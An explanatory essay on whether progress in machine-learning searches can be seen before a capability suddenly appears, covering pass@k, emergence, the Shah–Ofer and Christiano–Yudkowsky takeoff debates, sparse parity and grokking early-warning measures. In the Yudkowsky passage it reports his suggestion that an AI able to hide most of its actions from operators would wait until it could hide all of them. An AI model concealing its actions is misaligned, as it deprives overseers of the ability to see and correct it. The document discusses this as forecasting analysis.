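# Measuring progress in search-based machine learning before capabilities appear

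## What it means to see progress before a capability appears

Many machine-learning methods find solutions by search. A computer tries many candidates, or adjusts one candidate many times, and scores each version. Sometimes the score improves steadily. In other cases it stays flat for most of the search and then rises sharply, so the people running the search, and anyone trying to predict its outcome, have little information until the search is nearly over. If another measurement could show progress earlier, it would help people forecast when AI systems will gain an ability and decide which research to keep funding.

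A four-digit lock shows the difference. There are 10,000 possible codes, and an ordinary lock opens only with the right one, so a thief may need all 10,000 tries and will need about 5,000 on average. If a defective lock clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries for each and 40 in all.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Opening it by blind search takes 50 billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if each dial clicks when it is set correctly. In general, a lock with *n* dials of *b* settings has *b*ⁿ codes, but someone listening for clicks needs at most *b* × *n* tries. Simon added in a footnote that the example may exaggerate the saving because it assumes that all arrangements are equally probable. The saving also depends on the dials being independent,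 so that a dial that has clicked never has to be changed.

The terms used for larger searches also apply to the lock. A *search process* is any procedure that finds a solution by generating and testing candidates or by adjusting them. An *intermediate signal* is information, available before success, that distinguishes a search close to success from one far from it, such as the click of a dial. A *progress measure* is a quantity chosen to provide an intermediate signal, such as the number of dials that have clicked so far. A *plateau* is a stretch of a search in which measured performance does not improve. Whether a plateau appears depends on what is measured. If the thief's employer asks only whether the lock is open, both locks show a plateau until the last try, but anyone counting clicks on the defective lock sees four steps.

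A *near-miss* is a candidate that falls short of the target but is visibly better than an ordinary failure. For any code, 36 others differ from it in exactly one digit. These are near-misses on the clicking lock, but on the silent lock they fail like any other wrong code, and the thief learns nothing about the rest from trying one. About a third of all codes have at least one digit right, so on the clicking lock the first click usually comes early.

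Time spent can carry some information even without clicks. The *hazard rate* is the chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far. A thief who crosses off each failed code has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first try and a 1 in 1,000 chance after 9,000 failures. A thief who dials at random and keeps no list has the same chance on every try. Most searches in machine learning have far too many candidates for anyone to cross off a useful share of them.

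### How searches propose and judge candidates

*Gradient training* is the usual way to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It adjusts a single candidate network. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they are. The training procedure uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves them all a small step that way, and repeats with a new batch. The operators watch a plot of the loss over time.

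A language model's loss on each token (a word or part of a word) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Its perplexity, which expresses the same quantity as a number of equally likely choices, is 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the loss from pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, as a measure of how well a model compresses text. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, adds that researchers can use this loss to forecast a model's strength after that stage. But the loss is averaged over a great deal of text, so it can fall smoothly while the model still lacks a particular skill.

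On a narrow task, the loss itself can stall. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair (modulo 17). The loss stayed high and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network already gave the first answer correctly, which only required copying, but failed on the others.

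In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The candidate is the system's current way of choosing actions, and the operators see the average reward or the share of attempts that succeed. If the reward is 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise, this number stays at zero until an attempt succeeds. The alternative is *partial credit*, a score or reward for an incomplete solution.

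Operators can also look for rare successes by making more attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@100 of about 10% and a pass@1,000 of about 63%. A tester who allows only one attempt per problem will probably miss a weak ability that a thousand attempts would probably reveal.

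*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidates. In each round it scores them, favours the better ones, and alters or combines those to make new candidates. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies this to computer programs. A large language model writes edits to existing programs, and a fixed piece of code called the evaluator runs each result and gives it a numerical score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolving programs were mostly search methods themselves, and the evaluator scored each program by the best mathematical construction that program could find in a fixed time. Evolutionary search can also be framed as reinforcement learning. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a reinforcement-learning environment in which the state is a program, the actions are edits and the reward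 is the evaluator's score.

How much progress the operators of such a search can see depends on the evaluator's scoring rule. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search methods for geometry problems, gives a score of 1 to a convex arrangement of points without a certain kind of flaw. A convex arrangement with *k* flaws gets 0.50 + 0.49/(1 + *k*), which is about 0.55 for nine flaws, 0.66 for two and 0.75 for one. The best score in the population therefore rises as the search finds arrangements with fewer flaws. If the rule instead gave 1 to a perfect arrangement and 0 to all others, the best score would stay at 0 until the search found a perfect one.

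*Neural architecture search* looks for a good network design, including the number of layers and how they connect. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey, divides these methods into a search space (the possible designs), a search strategy (how to pick the next design) and a way of estimating performance. The score is usually validation accuracy, the share of correct answers on data the network did not see in training. Measuring it requires gradient training on every design tried, which takes a lot of compute. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey with the same title, mentions a shortcut that predicts final accuracy by extrapolating the learning curve from early training. This shortcut needs an intermediate signal in early training. If a design's accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, the design would look bad early on and the search would drop it.

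### Sudden along which axis?

People who disagree about whether a capability appeared suddenly are often measuring it against different variables. One such variable is the number of steps in a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at many points in training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their *seed*, or random starting point. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. For most of the 143,000-step run, those copies are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump could have taken up to 1,000 steps. The jump came at different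 points for different seeds, and for some seeds in the smaller models it never came.

Another axis runs from smaller to larger models, with each point standing for a finished model. Most discussion of *emergence*, an abrupt rise in measured performance, concerns this axis. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, quotes Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition of an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers apply the word to any ability that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Only the abrupt rise, either during a training run or across model sizes, matters for seeing progress in advance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models, though the choice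 of scoring rule can also affect how sharp a rise looks.

An ability can jump along one of these axes without jumping along the other. In the Pythia experiment, larger models learned the task earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten seeds succeeded. A researcher who trained one model of each size and tested it only at the end of training might see the smaller models fail and the larger ones succeed, and conclude that the ability has a threshold. With ten models of each size, the researcher could see the share of successful runs rise gradually with size, even though each successful run had jumped during training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports similar variation between seeds in models trained on addition and tested on longer problems. At many sizes the results fell into a high group and a low group, and the researchers could make the curve across sizes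 look abrupt or smooth by choosing which seeds to include.

The remaining axis is calendar time, where each point represents the state of a whole field or company. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses them for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. We cannot tell from this bend whether the loss fell smoothly within any one training run. The bend may have more to do with how the company worked. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed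 the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is true.

Measures can show different trends even on the same axis. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But of the four metrics it compared, the one built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2 fitted a single straight line, with no acceleration. More fundamentally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. If so, the scale may account for part of an apparent leap or lull in progress.

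### Why nobody sees anything

A search may show no progress because there is no intermediate signal to find. This is true of the silent lock, but we know that only because we know how the lock works. A flat curve cannot show that a neural network has no intermediate signal, because it rules out progress only on the quantity measured. In some of the artificial tasks that Baherwani and colleagues set, the networks' loss did not improve at all, but that result alone does not show whether something else was changing inside them.

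A signal may also exist without anybody measuring it. Gopalani and Hu found that a measure of attention (how much weight their small network gives to each earlier number) rose while the loss was still nearly flat, though they needed to know the finished solution to compute it. In a simpler case, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 reached a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o, although the two models had nearly equal pretraining losses. Lorica attributes a large part of the improvement to reinforcement learning, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. Anyone who tracked only pretraining loss would have concluded that progress had stalled between the two models.

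Progress can also be visible only to insiders. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins by stating that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. Companies have commercial reasons for this secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) greeted the figures with relief and wrote that a closed laboratory had finally released information to support the claim in his title.

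Disclosure doesn't always give the public the most informative evidence. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so insiders were uncertain too. Outsiders sometimes do have useful information. gw maintains that public and widely understood information already explained most of the jump in OpenAI's figures.

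The right remedy depends on which of these explanations holds. Publishing results helps only if somebody has already measured the right thing, and better measurement helps only if there is a signal to measure. If there is no signal, the remaining option is to change the search, for example by replacing an all-or-nothing score with partial credit.

### What would count as a warning

A progress measure can rise before a capability appears and still be a poor guide. Its usefulness depends on its *lead time*, which is how far in advance it warns of the capability, and on how often it gives a *false alarm*, which is a warning in a case where the capability never appears. Suppose ten training runs differ only in seed, and six eventually succeed. An internal measurement rises in all six, with an average lead time of 5,000 steps. It also rises in two of the four runs that fail, so two of its eight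 warnings are false alarms. A researcher who examined only the six successful runs would miss both false alarms.

Testing a progress measure requires failed runs as much as successful ones. A lower warning threshold usually gives more notice but also more false alarms. Lead time is measured in the units that progress is plotted against, such as training steps. A few thousand steps may be enough notice for an engineer deciding whether to stop a run, but they are of little use to someone trying to predict which year a capability will arrive.

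Can anyone see progress in these searches before they succeed, and if so, how early and with how many false alarms? If not, what can forecasters still say about when a capability will arrive? And how should funders decide whether to keep funding a project when one near success looks the same as one that will fail?

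## Would a large search find near-misses before it succeeds?

If near-misses are much more common than full solutions, a search will probably find a near-miss first. A small search may even find one before anyone runs the large search that succeeds. Forecasters would then get a warning from the best results so far, without measuring anything inside the search.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended this idea in 2020 in an exchange with the commenter Ofer, under issue 80 of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah had written there that gradual progress towards powerful AI was much more likely than a sudden jump. Ofer described a scenario with such a jump. A leading laboratory spends $1 billion on one neural architecture search, over a slightly new range of designs. The search happens to find a complicated design that, after a great deal of training, produces an artificial general intelligence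 (AGI), though no earlier system had come close. An AGI is a system with abilities about as broad as a human's.

### What ten times the budget buys

Shah first asked how a search could find such a design. Shah thought a sudden jump requires a *fragile* solution, one that stops working after even a slight change. Local search improves a candidate through small changes, so it can find a fragile solution, such as the silent lock's, only if it happens to start there.

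Ofer answered that the scenario doesn't need fragility, because a single run could improve gradually and pass through designs that were almost AGI. Only the laboratory would see these near-misses, and the warning would last no longer than the rest of the run. Ofer found this most plausible if nobody had run a search of similar size before, or if the search took a very different path through the possible designs from earlier searches. A different random seed might be enough to change the path.

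Shah then argued that researchers who work by trial and error would have no reason to jump from a $1 million search to a $1 billion search without trying $10 million in between. Ofer accepted this, and even supposed that a $100 million search came just before the successful one, but took no view on whether the $100 million search would produce something close to AGI.

With ten times the money, a laboratory can try up to ten times as many designs, or designs up to ten times as large. Shah saw no reason why the extra size should turn a network nowhere near AGI into an AGI, and thought that experience in machine learning suggested it would not. Shah also argued mathematically that if a search picks designs at random, ten times as many picks give at most ten times the chance of success, whether or not the solution is fragile.

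This limit rules out some surprises. If the $1 billion search has a 63% chance of success, the $100 million search must have had a chance of nearly 10%. But Ofer's scenario could still easily happen. With those figures, the cheaper search fails and the more expensive one succeeds 57% of the time.

Shah next considered how good the best design would be. Suppose every design has a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. The chance that *n* random designs all score below *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the best of them scores *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. This is 0.990 for 100 designs and 0.999 for 1,000. Shah concluded that once a search has tried many designs, trying more makes almost no difference.

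A larger search can make a capability much more likely to appear while barely raising the best score. Suppose the capability needs a score above 0.999. A search of 100 designs succeeds 9.5% of the time and a search of 1,000 succeeds 63% of the time, although their average best scores differ by less than 0.01. The smaller search could still give a warning, since its best design scores above 0.98 in 87% of cases, but people would need to know the threshold to use it.

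The result also depends on all scores being equally likely. Shah acknowledged that real searches probably face a larger share of poor designs, and replied that gradient descent and evolutionary search exist to deal with this. The result is very different if a few designs are vastly better than the rest. Suppose half of all designs score above 2, a tenth above 10, a hundredth above 100, and so on without limit. The best of 100 designs then has a median score of about 145, and the best of 1,000 has a median of about 1,443, so drawing ten times as many designs raises the median best score about tenfold.

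### How often a near-miss would come first

Ofer objected that real architecture searches use reinforcement learning or evolution instead of random draws, and that a solution can survive small changes and still be extremely rare. If one design in 10¹⁰ is a full solution, a search that tries far fewer than 10¹⁰ designs is nearly ten times as likely to succeed with ten times the budget. Shah replied that however rare full solutions are, solutions almost as good are less rare, and suggested as an illustration that these near-misses might be 1 in 10⁹.

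With these figures and random draws, the first hit of either kind is a near-miss with probability 10/11, or 91%. Suppose that $100 million pays for 10⁹ draws. The search then has a 63% chance of finding at least one near-miss, about a 10% chance of finding a full solution, and a one-in-three chance of finding neither. So even if near-misses are ten times as common as full solutions, the cheaper search often gives no warning. The 91% is higher because it includes cases where the near-miss and the full solution turn up in the same search.

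The answer changes quickly with the ratio between near-misses and full solutions. In this table, full solutions remain at 1 in 10¹⁰.

| Near-misses per full solution | Chance that the first hit is a near-miss | Chance that 10⁹ draws include a near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 63% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Shah expected the real ratio to be far above ten. A design might have 1,000 settings with ten options each, which makes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs. If only one of them is the best, Shah expected that designs almost as good would be several orders of magnitude more common, and that a search would therefore almost certainly find one of those first.

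A large search seems likely to find designs close to the best one first, because 9,000 designs differ from it in one setting and about 40 million differ in two. But these designs are near-misses only if they also perform well, and in some tasks they don't. In a task called sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits hidden among many, a network that uses all but one of the right bits still does no better than chance, so none of the millions of almost-correct designs is a near-miss.

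The evaluator also has to detect the near-miss. If it detects only one in ten, a ratio of ten is no better than a ratio of one, and the chance of a warning from 10⁹ draws falls from 63% to about 10%. If it reports only complete success, the chance is zero. A more sensitive test can report too many false near-misses. On average, 10⁹ draws contain one true near-miss, but a test that wrongly flags one ordinary failure in a million would also report about 1,000 false ones.

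### Where Shah and Ofer ended up

Random draws would never find anything in a space of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ designs. Even if all 40 million close neighbours of the best design were near-misses, they would make up less than 1 in 10⁹⁹² of the total. A search of such a space has to be local, following a path of improvements. Ofer's last objection was that the near-misses to count in a local search are those from which the search would *not* go on to find an AGI.

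If small improvements lead from a near-miss to a full solution, a run that finds the near-miss will probably find the solution soon afterwards, unless its budget runs out first. People then see no near-miss in any earlier project. If the search instead gets stuck at the near-miss, people see it early but learn little about how much work remains, because no series of small improvements leads from it to the solution. With a deceptive objective, following a rising score can even take a search away from the solution.

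Ofer added that the $1 billion search in the scenario could find near-misses before it finds an AGI. Shah agreed, and said that the $100 million search would have found them too. Shah reasoned that a near-miss would need slightly less of whatever let the larger search reach AGI, and that the smaller search would have had enough. Both accepted that near-misses would probably come first, but they did not settle whether these would appear in an earlier project, where they could serve as a warning, or only in the final run.

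Shah's last claim holds only if finding a full solution takes at least ten times the search budget of finding a near-miss. Nobody knows whether it does. In a small space of designs, researchers could find out by training every design and counting the near-misses and full solutions, but for AGI both 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ were made-up numbers.

The best evidence in the exchange was indirect. Shah pointed out that spending more on architecture search had so far brought relatively small improvements, and asked why the next few increases in spending should be different. Ofer distrusted such trends because extrapolating from data before 2011 would have missed the rise of deep learning. Shah answered that computing power had changed at that point, and that extrapolating based on computing power instead of calendar time would probably have worked well.

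Even if Shah was right, the warning might be short. Ofer summed up Shah's position as the claim that, just before a laboratory creates the first AGI, its researchers would be very unlikely to think they had almost no chance of creating one in the next 30 days. Shah had not been thinking about the researchers' beliefs but accepted the statement for much the same reasons. Shah was less certain whether a near-miss would alarm anyone, and treated that as a separate question.

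### Does smooth progress look smooth?

Shah's argument resembles a more general one about technology. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out how to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world. Christiano therefore predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

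This prediction assumes that near-misses exist, that people build and use them, and that a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful as the better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected AI to improve very suddenly, argued against the last assumption in 2021. He and Christiano then debated it in an online chat.

Yudkowsky accepted that some part of the process is always continuous, but denied that the results have to look smooth to observers. The first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago in 1942, and Yudkowsky noted that there had been an almost critical reactor one hour earlier. In a reactor like this, each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple of the one before. Starting from a million neutrons, a multiple of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, but a multiple of 1.001 gives about 22 billion. An observer would see steady progress towards 1 by measuring the multiple,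 but almost nothing until the end by measuring power output.

Yudkowsky also argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 10% of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain, but they have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to conceal 95% of its actions from its operators would hold back until it could conceal all of them, so a near-miss might stay hidden.

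Christiano's essay had already addressed the example of chimpanzees. Evolution selected for reproduction, whereas AI developers select for usefulness. Christiano argued that a search tends to improve steadily on the quantity it optimises, while other quantities can change very quickly. Yudkowsky replied that the human brain still shows that a small addition to a design can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for.

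Christiano's distinction is useful but only partly reassuring for forecasters. Developers train language models to reduce their loss, so by Christiano's principle a particular skill could appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly.

In the chat, Christiano expected AI systems to become gradually more useful in each field until their output matched that of humans. After that, their impact would take something like a year to double, whereas a sudden jump would imply doubling in weeks or less. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress.

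### The role of competition

Much of Christiano's confidence rests on economics. In a later conversation, he and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. By one estimate, the previous best method of its type would have needed about four times as many. Yudkowsky thought this jump might refute Christiano's view, if it was as large as it seemed. Christiano guessed that the two preceding years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so he did not find another fourfold gain very surprising, especially on a problem few people were working on.

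Christiano then stated the view as two claims that typically hold but have exceptions. Giant jumps are surprising in a field where many people are making slow, steady progress, and a field worth a lot of money usually attracts many people. Yudkowsky asked whether the view depended on AGI coming from a mainstream line of research, and Christiano agreed that it relied on something like that. A major AI application that came from a clever idea in a field with few people working on it would count seriously against Christiano's position.

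Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. They discussed with Ajeya Cotra how far it had broken the trend. Christiano calculated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaGo's successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or 16 years of progress in about five. After allowing for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, his best guess was that it was about ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go programs.

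Yudkowsky worried that after any jump, people could find a measure that made it look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But a forecaster using that graph would have expected AlphaGo's level of play about a decade later than it arrived.

Neither side was certain. Christiano still gave a sudden jump a probability of about one third, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). How often past technologies jumped and how crowded a field must be before jumps become rare are both empirical questions.

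### Small steps and new designs

Shah also treated research as a local search, in which scientists make small changes to existing ideas. Some people in later online debates about AI progress reject this comparison. Gradient training can turn one network into another of the same design through many tiny changes to its parameters, but technologies have no common set of parameters to adjust. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually modifying a carriage, or the atomic bomb by adjusting TNT. The transformer was also a new kind of network, which nobody could have reached by adjusting the parameters of an older one.

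Architecture search combines jumps between designs with small training steps within each one. But small steps don't guarantee visible progress, as the sudden jumps in the Pythia training runs showed. Jumps between designs can also add up to smooth progress if there are many and each brings a small gain. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 innovations made training 15 times as fast, an average gain of about 14% each.

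The transformer was less of a leap than it may appear. Attention, its central mechanism, had been in use in machine translation for about three years. Language models improved at a fairly steady rate before and after the transformer, with perhaps some acceleration. By one account, the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, even though cars did not develop from horses. A new technology may go through a long period as a poor prototype and replace the old one only when it becomes slightly better. Someone looking for near-misses would have had to follow the prototypes, not just the best existing technology.

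In AI, which near-misses to look for depends on which line of research will succeed. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that superintelligence will come from what it calls "brain-like AGI" instead of from larger language models. If that is correct, the relevant near-misses would be early brain-like systems, and steady progress in language models would reveal little about how close those systems were to superintelligence.

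## Experiments on what changes inside a network before its performance jumps

If a near-miss scores no better than an ordinary failure, the score cannot show that a jump in performance is near, but a measurement inside the network might. Researchers have mostly tested this on small networks and artificial tasks, where they know exactly what the network has to learn. One of the simplest of these tasks is sparse parity, in which an almost-correct guess scores no better than any other wrong guess.

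### Why a nearly correct guess scores nothing

Each example in sparse parity is a row of *n* bits, each randomly +1 or −1. The network has to learn to predict the label, which is the product of *k* of these bits. Their positions are the same in every example but are not given to the network. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600 possible sets of positions.

Suppose the hidden bits are 1, 2 and 3, and a network multiplies bits 1, 2 and 4 instead. Bits 1 and 2 affect its answer and the label in the same way, so its answer is right only when bit 4 equals bit 3, which happens half the time. This is no better than chance. Of the 19,599 wrong sets, 141 contain two of the hidden bits, but they are no more accurate than the others, so accuracy alone can't show that a network has found two of the three bits.

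Little more than 50 examples contain enough information to find the hidden bits. Writing the bits as 0 and 1 turns each example into a linear equation, and ordinary algebra can then solve the equations together. Gradient training instead updates the parameters using averages over many examples, and those averages contain very little information about the hidden bits.

A theorem makes this precise for *statistical query* methods, which learn only from averages. Each query returns the average, over all examples, of any chosen quantity between −1 and 1, with an error of up to *τ*. Because different parities are uncorrelated, each answer gives useful information about at most roughly 1/*τ*² possible sets. With errors of up to 0.1, that is about 100 sets per query, so covering all 19,600 takes about 196 queries. More precise answers cover more sets but need more data, since the error of an average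 over *B* examples is about 1/√*B*. Either way, the method has to process roughly one example for every possible set. It can do little better than trying each set in turn, and for a fixed *k* the number of sets grows as *n*ᵏ.

### Progress that accuracy does not show

Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that ordinary gradient training comes close to this limit. They trained 15 kinds of network on parities of *k* bits out of *n*, where *k* was two, three or four and *n* was 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate (the size of each training step), every kind solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of attempts. The number of steps grew roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of *k*. In almost every kind, accuracy stayed near chance for most of the run and then rose quickly.

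Across a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none finish much sooner than the median, which suggests that the networks were not finding the hidden bits by random search. A random search might produce the same curve, with no progress to see during the plateau. But it would have the same chance of succeeding at every step, so about 7% of runs should finish in the first tenth of the median time.

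Runs with the same starting parameters also took similar amounts of time to reach the jump, even when they saw different random examples, whereas runs with different starting parameters took very different amounts of time. The starting parameters therefore largely determine when the jump will come, though its timing can't be seen in the accuracy curve beforehand. Widening the network sped up learning by less and less, whereas adding blind searchers would keep shortening the search.

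The gradient is larger for the weights of the hidden bits from the first step. A single unit that outputs the sum of all the bits if it is positive, and zero otherwise, shows why. The gradient for a bit's weight depends on the average of the label multiplied by that bit, over examples where the sum is positive. If the bit is one of the *k* hidden bits whose product is the label, the multiplication cancels it and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. Otherwise, the result is a product of *k* + 1 bits. Whether the sum is positive depends more on short products than on long ones, so the hidden bits get larger gradients.

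For four hidden bits out of 51, the average is about 0.0011 for each hidden bit and about a sixteenth of that for every other bit. Distinguishing an average this small from noise takes several hundred thousand examples. This roughly matches the theorem, since there are 249,900 possible sets. The proof by Barak and colleagues covers even values of *k* and a particular starting point, but their preliminary measurements suggest that the gap between hidden and other bits is also large enough in the other cases they tried.

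The jump is sudden because the hidden bits' weights grow faster as they get larger. In a simplified network that Barak and colleagues analysed, the weight of each hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other hidden bits' weights. With three hidden bits of equal weight *w*, that rate is *w*². A weight that starts at 1 then takes 0.5 units of time to reach 2, another 0.4 to reach 10, and only another 0.09 to reach 100. The other bits' weights don't grow, but there are so many of them that they keep accuracy near 50% until the hidden bits outweigh them.

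Barak and colleagues saw this growth by tracking *weight movement*, the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It increased during the plateau and looked different in networks trained on pure noise. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits are hidden, but someone who had never seen a successful run would not know how much movement to expect before the jump.

The network's answers can also reveal which individual bits the parity depends on, but only briefly. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, trained a large network on the parity of six hidden bits out of 100. Its accuracy jumped between about 9.7 million and 10.8 million steps. During the jump, its answers correlated with each of the six bits separately, and these correlations faded as training continued.

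Panigrahi and colleagues then trained a much smaller network to imitate a saved copy of the large one for a million steps, before switching to the finished version. The small network reached 100% accuracy when the saved copy came from the middle of the jump, but not when it came from the beginning or the end. The middle copy gave the small network feedback on partial progress that the original task did not provide. But this copy only existed once the large network had begun to improve, so it could not have been used to predict the large network's jump.

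### Grokking and measures taken from the finished network

The parity networks mostly saw new examples at every step. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly can memorise them first and learn the general rule much later, which researchers call *grokking*. Its accuracy on new examples stays low long after its accuracy on the training examples is perfect, then suddenly rises.

The best-known study of what changes inside a network before its performance jumps is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly learned the answers to these pairs, but it answered the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

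Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles of *a* and *b*, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer *c*. The comparison uses cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct. A single frequency *w* separates the correct answer from its neighbours only slightly, so the network adds up the results for five frequencies. Removing these five reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

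They built two progress measures from this. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works on its own. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after removing the five frequencies, so it measures how well the network can do by memorising.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it switched from memorised answers to the general method. Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The general method had therefore formed well before the test loss dropped. That drop came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when *weight decay*, a steady pressure towards smaller weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

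Nanda and colleagues, however, needed five frequencies from the finished network to compute these measures. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier copies of the network. Gopalani and Hu's measure of attention had the same limitation. It can show that progress occurred during a plateau, but a forecaster watching a capability form for the first time could not compute it. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

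### Looking for a warning without knowing the solution

Some later measures do not use the solution. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) measures how much the order of training batches matters. Xu takes a small training step on one batch and then another on a second batch, returns to the starting weights, and repeats the two steps in the opposite order. The distance between the two results, relative to the sizes of the steps, shows how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

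Xu tested this on translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The measure rose before grokking in 11 of 12 successful runs on the first task and all 15 on the second. Disturbances that increased the measure made grokking happen about 32% and 50% sooner, so the measure seems to be connected to the process that causes the jump.

In the slowest runs, 90% to 97% of the time to grokking remained when the rise came. But the counts of 11 and 15 include only successful runs, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them. Xu's formula for the lead time on the first task, 0.149 × *t*¹·¹⁸ for a network that groks at step *t*, cannot hold beyond about 39,000 steps, because it would give a lead time longer than *t*.

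In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) measured false alarms. They recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and tested how well a simple linear model could describe the changes over a short period. A large error suggested that the network was reorganising. On modular addition, the run that grokked ranked higher on this error in 93% of pairs containing one run that grokked and one that didn't.

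An alarm also needs a threshold. The table shows the results for five runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The baseline is the usual size of the error in each run.

| Error needed for an alarm | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
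| 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

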